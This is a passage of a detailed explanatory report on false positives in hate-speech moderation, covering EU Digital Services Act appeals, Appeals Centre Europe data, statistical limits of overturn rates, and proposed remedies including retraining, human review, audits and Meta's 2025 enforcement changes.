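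Article 20 then gives her at least six months to appeal free of charge through the app. People who report a video can appeal too, so if TikTok had cleared her reply, the politician's supporters could have contested that decision. TikTok must restore the video without undue delay if the appeal gives it sufficient grounds to conclude that the video broke no rule. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell her about the outside bodies.

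Article 20 also requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Software may still make the first decision alone, as it does for most of TikTok's removals. The article does not specify how much work a person must do on each appeal. A moderator who watches all 40 seconds of the student's video clearly meets the requirement, but a platform might argue that spending three seconds confirming the software's recommendation is enough.

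The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the law took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. These figures cover every kind of rule, so the success rate for hate speech could be much higher or lower. They also include decisions about accounts, where an appeal may succeed because the user supplies new information rather than because the platform misread a post.

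### Outside bodies and courts

If TikTok rejects her appeal, the student can take the dispute to any body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. The article doesn't require her to try the in-app appeal first. A certified body must be independent of both platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its members in a way that does not depend on who wins. It has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases.

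*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven such bodies were operating by September 2026. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened that month, decides complaints about illegal content, but the student would need a body that reviews how platforms apply their own rules, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. Most disputes concern those rules, since the European Commission found that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in early 2025 under their own terms.

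The review costs her nothing. Under Article 21, the platform pays the fees if she wins, and she does not have to reimburse the platform if she loses, unless she clearly acted in bad faith. Sullivan and colleagues report that platforms currently pay the fees regardless of who wins, and argue that this rewards dispute bodies for the number of cases they handle rather than the quality of their decisions. Their argument is about incentives and is not evidence of bad rulings, and they call for empirical research on the problem. The concern is reasonable because users choose the body, and one that often rules for users may attract more of them, even though the law keeps members' pay independent of the outcome.

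The platform must engage with the Article 21 process in good faith but does not have to follow the ruling. The student may go to court at any stage to seek a binding judgment, although this usually takes longer and costs more.

A user can win in court even if the platform judged the post correctly. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to restore posts about migrants that it had removed as hate speech. The court ruled this way because Facebook's terms did not guarantee users notice and a chance to respond. It did not rule that the posts complied with the hate-speech rule, so the case is not evidence of a false positive.

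### The position in the United States

American law gives platforms much more freedom. The First Amendment does not oblige a private company to carry anyone's speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects platforms from most lawsuits over content they remove in good faith. If the student lived in Ohio, TikTok could voluntarily offer her an appeal, but no federal law would give her a general right to an explanation, a human decision or outside review.

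Texas passed a law in 2021 that would require large platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent a challenge to the law back to the lower courts, which must consider whether the required explanations unduly burden the platforms' own speech.

The two systems are now the subject of a political dispute. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50* reports that the European Commission cites the nearly 50 million reversed decisions when American critics call the DSA a censorship tool. The number shows that Europeans often get their posts and accounts back, but not how many of these reversals resulted from the DSA, because large platforms already heard appeals before the law existed.

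### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram and Threads from people who have exhausted Meta's own appeals. The Board accepts cases from Americans too, but has no power over TikTok. Meta has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but may reject its advice on policy. The Board accepts only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, so it is better at exposing bad rules than at correcting everyday mistakes.

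Two of the Oversight Board's early cases concerned false positives of the kinds that activists and minority creators describe. In 2021, Facebook removed a picture of an Indigenous artwork about Canada's residential schools, whose title quoted "Kill the Indian, Save the Man". Software had flagged the post as possible hate speech, and two moderators in turn wrongly agreed. Meta restored it only after the Board selected the case. In the second case, Meta twice removed an Instagram post that listed Arabic slurs in order to reclaim them for queer people, and the Board ruled in the account's favour in 2022.

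### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

Appeals Centre Europe reviews far more cases than the Oversight Board. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, it was founded with a grant from the trust that Meta funds to run the Oversight Board, so it is fair to question its independence from Meta. Its rulings show little sign of favouritism, since it overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed, 47% of Instagram's and 49% of TikTok's.

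Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 of them fell within its remit and contained enough information. Of these, 5,194 concerned Facebook, 4,955 Instagram and 1,738 TikTok. The Centre's staff check each decision against the platform's own rules, including any exceptions, and take human rights into account. When they disagree with the platform, they overturn its decision.

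| Disputed decisions that the Centre reviewed | Reviewed | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals under any rule | 591 | 306 | 52% |
| Removals for hate speech | 77 | 35 | 45% |
| TikTok's removals under any rule | 83 | 41 | 49% |
| Reported hate that platforms left up | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |
| Reported hate that TikTok left up | 291 | 242 | 83% |

The Centre judged 35 of 77 hate-speech removals wrongful and overturned them. That proportion is high, but slightly lower than the rate for all removals. The rate was higher under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, where the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals. With only 77 hate-speech cases, chance alone could move the rate by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so the data cannot establish whether disputed hate-speech removals are wrong more or less often than others.

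The figures are even weaker evidence about TikTok's hate-speech removals, because the Centre doesn't publish separate figures for them. The 77 hate-speech cases come from several platforms, and the 83 TikTok cases involve every kind of rule. If TikTok had the same share of the hate-speech cases as of all reviewed removals, it would account for about 11 of the 77. The published totals also don't separate decisions made by software from those made by moderators.

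In March 2025, a TikTok user in Romania asked the Centre to review the suspension of an account for breaking the platform's hate-speech rule. TikTok supplied the post behind the suspension in May, about two months later. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and cancel the strike. TikTok later told the Centre that it had done so. The case shows that outside review can get a wrongly removed post restored, and that a single misjudged post can contribute to the loss of an account.

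The figures on reported hate that stayed online concern false negatives, and show that platforms that wrongly remove some posts also wrongly leave others up. However, most of these cases probably came from specialists. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote fair reporting (digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium) submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed over content left online. The Centre agreed with them in 68% of these cases. People who know the rules well and look for clear violations should win often, so their success rate can't be applied to everything that users report.

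TikTok's rate of 83% has the same limitation. TikTok may miss more hate than its rivals, or the organisations may have chosen stronger cases against it. If TikTok lowered its threshold for removal, it would catch more of these posts but also flag more harmless ones.

The overturn rate across all disputes was about two-thirds in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), 59% in the year to March 2026 and 74% in the year to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The last two periods overlap by six months, and the rise between them may reflect a different mix of cases, as with TikTok's accuracy figures, rather than worse decisions by platforms. Fraud and scams became the largest source of eligible disputes from April 2026, and in the earlier report the Centre had overturned 80% of decisions to leave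 up suspected scams.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The Centre reviews only removals that someone disputes and for which it has the content. Its 45% overturn rate for hate speech applies to those cases, not to all hate-speech removals. A simple calculation shows that the rate is a poor guide to how often platforms are wrong about removals that nobody disputed.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, creators appeal 100 of the removals, and a reviewer who is always right overturns 50. We then know that 50 removals were wrong and 50 were right, but nobody has re-examined the other 900. Without further assumptions, the share of removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 5% (50 videos), if all 900 were right, to 95% (950 videos), if all 900 were wrong.

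Let *a* be the share of removals that creators appeal and *o* the share of appeals that succeed. Then

lowest possible error share = a × o

highest possible error share = a × o + (1 − a)

Economists call these worst-case bounds, and Charles Manski did much to develop them. The table shows how the bounds change with the share of removals appealed, assuming half of all appeals succeed.

| Share of removals appealed | Lowest possible error share | Highest possible error share |
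|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 45% | 55% |

The bounds are always 1 − a apart. Deciding appeals more accurately makes the lower bound more reliable but does not narrow the range.

If unappealed removals are wrong no more often than appealed ones, the highest possible share in the example falls from 95% to 50%. This assumption is plausible, since someone who knowingly posted hate has less reason to appeal than someone who was misunderstood. It would fail if many wronged creators never learned that they could appeal, or had given up trying.

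Checking a small random sample of the unappealed removals would give a better estimate than any assumption about them. If a reviewer picked 100 of the 900 at random and found ten wrong, the best estimate would be 90 mistakes among the 900. Adding the 50 mistakes among the 100 appealed removals gives 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. Allowing for chance, the true share would probably be between about 10% and 20%.

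Missing content makes the share of wrongful removals even more uncertain in Appeals Centre Europe's data. The Centre decided nearly 1,800 disputes about removed content but could review only 591 of the items, and it overturned 306 of those removals. The share of disputed removals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if the platforms were right in every case the Centre could not review, to about 84%, if they were wrong in all of them. This range applies only to disputes that reached the Centre.

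When a platform has left a post up, the Centre can follow the user's link and judge the post for itself. It depends on the platform to supply a removed post, because the link no longer works. This helps explain why the reviewed cases include 1,433 complaints about missed hate but only 77 about hate-speech removals. These figures are therefore not evidence that missed hate is 19 times as common as wrongful removal.

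### Who appeals

Comparing reversals between groups of creators can be badly misleading when the groups appeal at different rates. Suppose that two groups each lose 1,000 videos, 200 of them wrongly. Creators in the first group appeal half of the wrongful removals, those in the second appeal a tenth, and all of these appeals succeed. The platform then restores 100 videos for the first group and 20 for the second, or 10% and 2% of removals. It appears to make five times as many mistakes with the first group, although it wrongly removed the same number of videos from each.

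There is little evidence about who appeals. Appeals Centre Europe publishes the countries its disputes come from, but no breakdown by race, sexuality, disability or type of speech. The most eligible disputes came from France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Germany. Relative to population, the most came from Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia. Media Diversity Institute Global is based in Belgium and digiQ in Slovakia, so a few active organisations may explain much of why those two countries rank so high.

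The purpose of the disputes is better documented. People wanted an account back in 44% of eligible cases, someone else's content removed in 39%, and their own content restored in only 16%. A creator like the student, with one removed video and a working account, is therefore in a fairly small minority of the Centre's users.

Language may keep some people from using the Centre. It can review posts in most EU languages, but people have to fill in its forms in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. The student could not submit hers in Slovak or Romani, though the Romanian user succeeded without a form in Romanian.

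Many other users may never have heard of Appeals Centre Europe. In its 2025 report, the Centre linked public awareness of outside review to how prominently platforms tell users about it. The Centre and other dispute bodies wrote to TikTok in July 2025 to ask for clearer information. TikTok replied in August that it expected to make changes by the end of the year. The dispute bodies asked about these changes in December and got no answer.

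Past experience may also affect who appeals. Among the Black TikTok creators whom Harris and colleagues interviewed, one had won every appeal, which would encourage most people to keep appealing. Others said that TikTok might remove a restored video again, which could make appealing seem pointless.

### Missing content and slow rulings

When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may issue a default decision, which rules for the user without a review. It issued 7,378 of these in the year to March 2026, or 72% of all its decisions. Because the Centre didn't review the content, these decisions don't show that the platforms were wrong. Counting them as overturned decisions would raise the Centre's overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

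Most of the default decisions concern account suspensions. The Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but has received relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 cases. Users won only about 35% of the cases the Centre could review, so many of those who won by default might have lost after a proper review. Winning by default also does little for users, because it does not oblige the platform to restore the account.

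The Centre describes several of the platforms' explanations. Some say they cannot find the post, although the user has supplied the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed were necessary. Others send different information, such as the short biography from the user's profile. Some argue that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, which the Centre rejects. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

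Companies differ in how much they cooperate with Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre reviewed content in at least 37% of the eligible disputes about TikTok but about 19% of those about Facebook and Instagram. This is a rough measure of cooperation, because some cases were still open and the Centre could view some posts through a link. The difference fits a July 2026 headline in the *Walsroder Zeitung*, "Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert" ("TikTok cooperates, Meta stonewalls"). Google has supplied the least, two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested in the year to September 2026.

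The Centre is also slow. It took 65 days on average to decide a dispute in the year to March 2026, and has since shortened this by two weeks. If the student had applied on the day TikTok removed her video, a 65-day case would have ended with only 25 days left before her strike expired. If TikTok had reduced the video's visibility instead of removing it, she could not have used the Centre before March 2026.

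Platforms can also ignore the ruling. The three organisations obtained more than 1,000 decisions about content that platforms had left up, and the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that platforms rejected the others or did not respond. These cases were about hate left online, and platforms may be more willing to restore a removed post, as TikTok did for the Romanian user. The Centre does not receive consistent information about what platforms do after its rulings, so it can't publish a compliance rate for removals.

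An outside study, the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (2026), identified much the same problems. It examined disagreements over which decisions are eligible, how platforms share case information and inform users, who pays, and whether platforms carry out rulings. It drew on interviews and other consultation with platforms, dispute bodies and regulators. It concluded that the system works and is developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation.

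### Appeals answered by software

An appeal is most useful when the second reviewer does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If software wrongly removes 1,000 videos and every creator appeals, moderators who recognise four in five of the mistakes would restore 800 videos. The same software, given the same information, would probably restore hardly any. A different model might do much better, but it could make the same mistakes about reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse if its developers trained it on similar labels.

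Meta said in March 2026 that it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). Months later it laid off thousands of employees, including people who did this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Constantin recounts several cases that the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta told her she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Meta also deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group celebrating Juneteenth, over alleged child-exploitation material.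 Hackers had taken over her accounts, so Meta may have correctly identified the material but wrongly held her responsible for it.

Neither ban was for hate speech, but Hanson's case is relevant to the rule against automated appeals because she runs her business from Portugal, where the DSA applies. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated. If software alone decided it, Meta broke Article 20, but Hanson could not have told this from the refusal, which would look the same whether or not a person had read her appeal. Article 20 also requires platforms to tell users about outside dispute bodies when they reject an appeal. A message that rules out further review could easily discourage someone from looking for one.

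Meta denies that AI has made its moderation worse. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts in the newspaper's investigation. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new system. But Meta's percentages do not separate first decisions from appeals, so the software could make fewer mistakes overall and still be bad at detecting its own mistakes on appeal.

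In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that users apparently could not add an explanation or supporting evidence to an appeal. Meta replied that it had already changed its appeals process and was complying with the law.

Being able to add context to an appeal matters particularly for counter-speech. If the student had posted her reply on Instagram, a reviewer might have seen only the six seconds of abuse and the politician's sentence on the screen. With a text box in the appeal form, she could have explained that she was quoting him and attached a link or document showing the original speech. Without one, a second reviewer would have had the same material that the first reviewer misread.

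The case ended without a fine. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that people who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and can attach up to three files, though a reviewer still has to read what they write. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the improvements superficial and lists unjustified account bans among the unsolved problems.

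## Proposed corrections and how far each has been tested

Researchers, campaigners and companies have proposed more than a dozen remedies for false positives, including Meta's text box for appeals. Some would change the detector, and others would change the penalty or the review that follows. Most of the measured results come from written posts, so the remedies' effect on short videos is largely inferred.

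### Training data and labels

A detector trained on few harmless uses of a slur tends to classify the slur as hate, so the obvious remedy is to add more harmless uses to its training data. The *TikTok series* (2024) from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, recommended training TikTok's systems on counter-speech as well as hate and retraining them regularly.

A few hundred examples can be enough to train a classifier in favourable conditions. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained one classifier on about 760 Italian tweets and another on about 610 Spanish ones to recognise when people were reclaiming an LGBTQ-related term. On held-out tweets, the F1 score was 0.90 in Italian and 0.67 in Spanish. The Spanish classifier was right 83.5% of the time, slightly less often than if it had labelled every tweet as not reclaiming a term.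 Tedeschini and Fasulo attribute the gap between the languages mainly to the Italian model having already learned to detect hate speech, which the Spanish one had not.

The public version of *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang that community members checked, contains only harmless sentences. Researchers can use it to count false flags, but a detector trained on it alone might learn that slurs are always harmless. The detector would also need examples of the same words in real attacks.

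Bias-reducing training tackles the link between a group's name and the hate label. In the HateXplain collection, 97% of sentences with words such as "Muslim" carried that label. If 970 hateful and 30 harmless sentences contain the word, engineers can add 940 harmless ones, after which the word alone no longer points either way. Dixon and colleagues, who measured this bias in 2018, reduced it by balancing the data in this way and reported no loss in overall quality. Another method adds a penalty during training whenever a score changes with the group's name:

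training loss = classification error + λ × (score with "gay" − score with "straight")²

A larger λ pushes the two scores closer together but somewhat reduces accuracy on the training examples. The weakness is that swapping names sometimes changes the meaning. For example, "white power" is a white-supremacist slogan, but "Black power" is not. Neither method does much to reduce false positives on dialect or quoted abuse, because the group's name doesn't cause them.

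Better examples still need correct labels, which many researchers recommend getting from the groups that the slurs target. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested how much such annotators agree. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and asked each to judge 100 posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay men and 0.21 for the one against women.

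Knowing whether a post's author belonged to their group barely helped annotators agree on whether to report it. Agreement was 0.18 when they assumed the author was a member and 0.15 when they assumed the author was an outsider. The annotators received no training, so clearer instructions might have raised these figures. But the results undermine the idea that any member of a group can supply the correct label. A platform could instead record how many annotators would report a post, and remove it only if a large majority would. The labelling was cheap, at $45 a person or $945 in all, but it requires people to read abuse aimed at themselves.

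### Context about the speaker

A detector might do better if it knew who was speaking, since the same slur can be acceptable from one person and abusive from another. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* proposes letting a model retrieve relevant background, such as the conversation around a post or the user's past interactions.

Tedeschini and Fasulo tested whether estimating a Twitter user's identity improves a classifier for reclaimed terms. They used a language model to predict from each tweet and its author's biography whether the author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ community. They then trained a second network on these predictions and combined it with the classifier. The F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.88 in Italian and from 0.67 to 0.64 in Spanish, but chance could explain both changes. The original classifier had already received the biographies,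 so the test shows only that estimating identity as a separate step added nothing. It doesn't show whether the biographies themselves are useful.

Many user biographies don't indicate whether the user is gay. One Spanish speaker who cheerfully applied a slur to himself described himself only as an architect in Popayán, Colombia. A platform could also check his contacts or viewing history, but it would then be recording users' sexuality to decide who may say what. Gay users who have not come out would have to disclose their sexuality to get the same protection as others.

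### Written policies and reasons

Language models can follow instructions, so engineers can explain a rule's exceptions in words without retraining the model. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tried explaining the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them to object. They tested GPT-4 on hateful statements and on experts' replies countering them.

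| Instructions to GPT-4 | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hate caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With examples of use and mention | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With an explanation of the difference | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| With both, reasoning step by step | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full instructions removed more than four-fifths of the false flags but made the model miss about 3% of the hate it had previously caught. The test was small. The published percentages fit a fall from 23 false flags to four in about 259 judgments. With the plain question, the error rate also varied by the group the counter-speech defended, from 12% for Jews to under 1% for migrants. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may not improve by the same amount.

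Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people could disguise hate as counter-speech to take advantage of the exception. If a model excused every quotation, the politician's supporters could repost his insult under the title "Can you believe he said this?" and enjoy the clip in the comments.

Ordinary posts are a harder test than matched pairs of hate and replies. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a full day of public tweets from September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them, and about 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1, given no examples, caught most of the hate but with very low precision. None of the older classifiers achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. Most of their false positives were rude posts that attacked no protected group, but they also flagged quoted hate.

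Platforms report better results with their own models but publish few details. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, but did not name those areas. Meta was also using the models to take posts out of moderators' queues when the models classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule. This reduces false positives and leaves moderators more time for difficult cases.

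A model can also generate reasons for its classification, as Kuaishou's does. If the reason for flagging the Roma student's video were "the speaker calls Roma vermin", a moderator would see that the model had attributed the politician's words to her. But even a plausible reason may not be what produced the classification, and a fluent explanation of a wrong flag could persuade a hurried moderator to confirm it.

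### People for the doubtful cases

A detector too inaccurate to remove posts on its own can still be useful for choosing which posts people should check. In the Twitter data, about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Moderators who checked only those tweets would read 32,000 of every million and find about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones. About 21 of every 22 tweets they read would be harmless, but those would stay online if the moderators judged them correctly.

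Tonneau and colleagues simulated human review of tweets, with moderators starting from those that combined high hate-speech scores with high engagement. With the number of moderators the platform reported, review would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and $21 million a year for German. Doing so for all eight languages in the study would have cost 7.9% of revenue, a serious expense for a company with thin profits. The study covered only text, and videos take longer to review than tweets.

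Moderators make mistakes too, and requiring two of them to agree before removal helps less than it sounds. Suppose each moderator wrongly confirms 10% of false flags and recognises 90% of real hate, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for removal | False flags confirmed | Real hate removed |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator decides | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two must agree | 1% | 81% |
| Majority, with a third if two disagree | 2.8% | 97.2% |

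The majority rule reduces both false positives and false negatives, and takes about 2.2 reviews per video. It would help much less if all the moderators tended to make the same mistakes, for example because none of them knew that a word had been reclaimed.

Moderators who specialise in a language and subject might correct such blind spots. ISD recommended that TikTok send doubtful hate cases to dedicated teams and give moderators realistic time to decide. It was mainly concerned with missed hate. Its analysts had found TikTok comments calling for people to shoot migrants, as well as coded slogans that a generalist might not recognise. Specialist knowledge should also help moderators recognise a rebuttal, but ISD did not test this. The proposal is expensive for small languages, because a platform needs several specialists in each to cover nights and holidays. Moderators on dedicated teams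 would also see more hate and bear more of the distress it causes.

### Milder penalties and questions before posting

If a platform cannot avoid mistakes, it can make them less harmful. Tonneau and colleagues suggest reducing the visibility of hateful posts instead of removing them, but did not test this. TikTok already limits the visibility of some demeaning stereotypes. With reduced visibility, the student's followers could still find her video, but strangers would no longer see it in their feeds.

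A milder penalty can also tempt a platform to punish more people. If it makes a wrongful action three times as bad as a miss instead of nine times, the formula for weighing the two errors lowers the threshold from 90% to 75%, and the platform acts on many more harmless videos. Creators may not notice or appeal these actions. The people attacked in a hateful video may benefit little if it still circulates among those who hate them.

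Meta lets users erase a first strike for a less serious violation by completing a short course on the rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Over three months, at least 80% of those who started the course finished it, and the programme removed more than two million strikes. Nearly half of the respondents had not known the rule. Meta did not report how many users broke a rule again. For someone whose post was harmless, the course removes the penalty quickly but is insulting, since it treats her as the one who made the mistake.

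Prompting users before they post would collect evidence of intent earlier. *The unappreciated role of intent* suggests asking users about their purpose when they share certain kinds of content. It cites research in which prompts and similar interruptions reduced offensive language, but none of that research measured whether users' answers prevent wrongful removals. Platforms also have a commercial reason to resist prompts, because they profit from making it easy to post.

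Uploaders can lie when asked why they are repeating an insult. Suppose 1,000 videos repeat a politician's insult, 100 to rebut it and 900 to attack people with it. If 90% of the rebutters and 20% of the attackers tick "I am quoting this to criticise it", the platform receives 90 true ticks and 180 false ones. A tick therefore raises the chance that a video is a rebuttal from 10% to 33%. That is enough to justify sending the video to a moderator, but not clearing it automatically, because two-thirds of the ticked videos are still attacks.

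A platform could question only uploaders whose videos are flagged, rather than everyone, before it removes the videos. TikTok is well placed to do this because it checks uploads before publication. It could hold the video, show the uploader what the software had flagged, and give them a minute to explain. The wait would expose no one to hate because the video would not yet be public. However, it would delay replies to breaking news, and someone would have to read the explanations.

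### New reviewers and feedback

An appeal gives more protection if the second reviewer is not the first one and doesn't know the first decision. People tend to defend their own judgments and follow their colleagues'. Platforms could measure the benefit by randomly assigning appeals to reviewers who can or cannot see the earlier decision, then comparing both sets of rulings with those of an expert panel. The main cost is extra staff, especially in languages for which a platform employs few moderators.

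*The unappreciated role of intent* also recommends returning moderators' corrections to the detector as training data, as Kuaishou does with some disputed videos. This can spread mistakes as well as correct them. If a moderator wrongly rejects the student's appeal, her video becomes a training example of confirmed hate. The examples would also come disproportionately from the groups that appeal most, so the detector would learn less about its mistakes on other groups' videos. Adding a random sample of unappealed removals would reduce that imbalance.

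### Random audits of removals

Random checks also measure how often a platform is wrong, without relying on people to complain. Suppose a platform states that 3% of its hate-speech removals are mistakes, and an auditor suspects that the true share is 6%. Checking 100 removals would be too few to settle the question, because either share could easily produce a result that looks like the other. If the true share is 3%, there is an 8% chance of finding six or more mistakes. If it is 6%, there is a 14% chance of finding three or fewer.

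The usual formula for the number of removals to check is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where *p₀* is 3% and *p₁* is 6%. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to about 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the higher share. The result is about 317 removals. The auditor would expect nine or ten mistakes at 3% and 19 at 6%, and could reject the platform's figure if there were 16 or more.

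Comparing two groups of creators takes more, because chance affects both samples:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish 3% in one group from 6% in the other, the auditor needs about 745 removals from each group. If two people each spent two minutes on every video, the audit would take about 100 hours. At $20 an hour, the wage Tonneau and colleagues assumed for moderators, it would cost about $2,000, so the number of videos is not a serious obstacle for a large platform.

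Auditors' mistakes make a difference between groups harder to detect. If auditors miss 20% of wrongful removals and wrongly dispute 2% of correct ones, groups in which 3% and 6% of removals are wrongful appear to have shares of 4.3% and 6.7%. This smaller gap doubles the required sample to about 1,500 removals per group.

Meta already audits random samples of its removals and reports its precision with a 95% confidence interval. It samples in many languages, but its description of the method mentions no breakdown by group of creator. Such a breakdown requires knowing which creators are Black, gay, disabled or Roma, and European data-protection law places special restrictions on such information. A leaked list of gay users could also endanger them in some countries.

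Platforms could ask creators to volunteer the information, but those who trust the company least would be the least likely to answer. Guessing it is intrusive, and wrong guesses make the groups' error shares look more alike than they are. In Spanish, the network that Tedeschini and Fasulo trained to guess LGBTQ affiliation agreed with the language model's labels 79% of the time. If an audit sorted creators into two equal groups with that accuracy, error shares of 6% and 3% would appear as 5.4% and 3.6%, and the auditor would need about 2,200 removals per group to detect the difference.

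An auditor could avoid asking about identity by sorting the removed videos into categories such as counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and everything else. This would directly test one of the main complaints from activists. But if only 5% of removals were counter-speech, the auditor would have to check about 15,000 removals to find 745 examples. The share of those removals that were mistakes is also not a false-positive rate, so the platform would still have to estimate how much harmless counter-speech its users post.

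### A higher threshold or a better detector

Any of these corrections could reduce wrongful removals by making the platform less likely to act or by making it better at telling hate from harmless speech. The earlier invented example, with a million uploads and 2,000 hateful clips, shows the difference most clearly. The figures in the second and third rows are also invented.

| System | Hateful clips caught | Hateful clips missed | Harmless clips flagged |
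|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 1,800 | 200 | 4,990 |
| Old detector, higher threshold | 1,300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Better detector | 1,850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The higher threshold wrongly flags 3,990 fewer harmless clips but leaves 500 more hateful ones online, or about eight fewer false flags for each extra miss. That ratio doesn't account for the harm to the people attacked in those 500 clips. These people often belong to the same groups as the creators whom false positives hurt, such as the Black TikTok creators who also had to delete racist comments from their own pages.

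A better detector reduces both false flags and missed hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3Guard model reduced both in English and German compared with the smaller one. In Arabic, it reduced only false flags, so a new model can be better in one language but only more lenient in another.

### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta provided the largest real test. On 7 January 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that automated filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, while Meta would wait for a user's report on lesser ones. Filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta said it was making the change because scanning for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes and too much censorship. It loosened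 its hate-speech rules at the same time. EFF, an American digital-rights group, condemned the looser rules but argued that sincere reforms of enforcement could protect both free expression and marginalised users.

Meta estimated that in December 2024 it had removed millions of items a day and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75% by August. It had switched off systems that made too many errors, given others additional signals, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before removal. The additional signals and reviews could make decisions more accurate, while switching off systems and raising thresholds mainly reduce the number of removals.

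Fewer removals mean fewer mistakes even if accuracy stays the same, as Social Media Today and the digital-rights group SMEX pointed out. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. If 15% had been wrong in both periods, mistakes would have fallen from 1.1 million to about 500,000.

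The share of removals that were wrong is more informative. It fell from an estimated 10–20% in December 2024 to about 10% in the third quarter of 2025 and 8–9% in mid-2026. This suggests that Meta's removals became more accurate, although the first estimate was rough and a higher threshold alone usually lowers this share. Nightingale reports in The Post Millennial that Meta still counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

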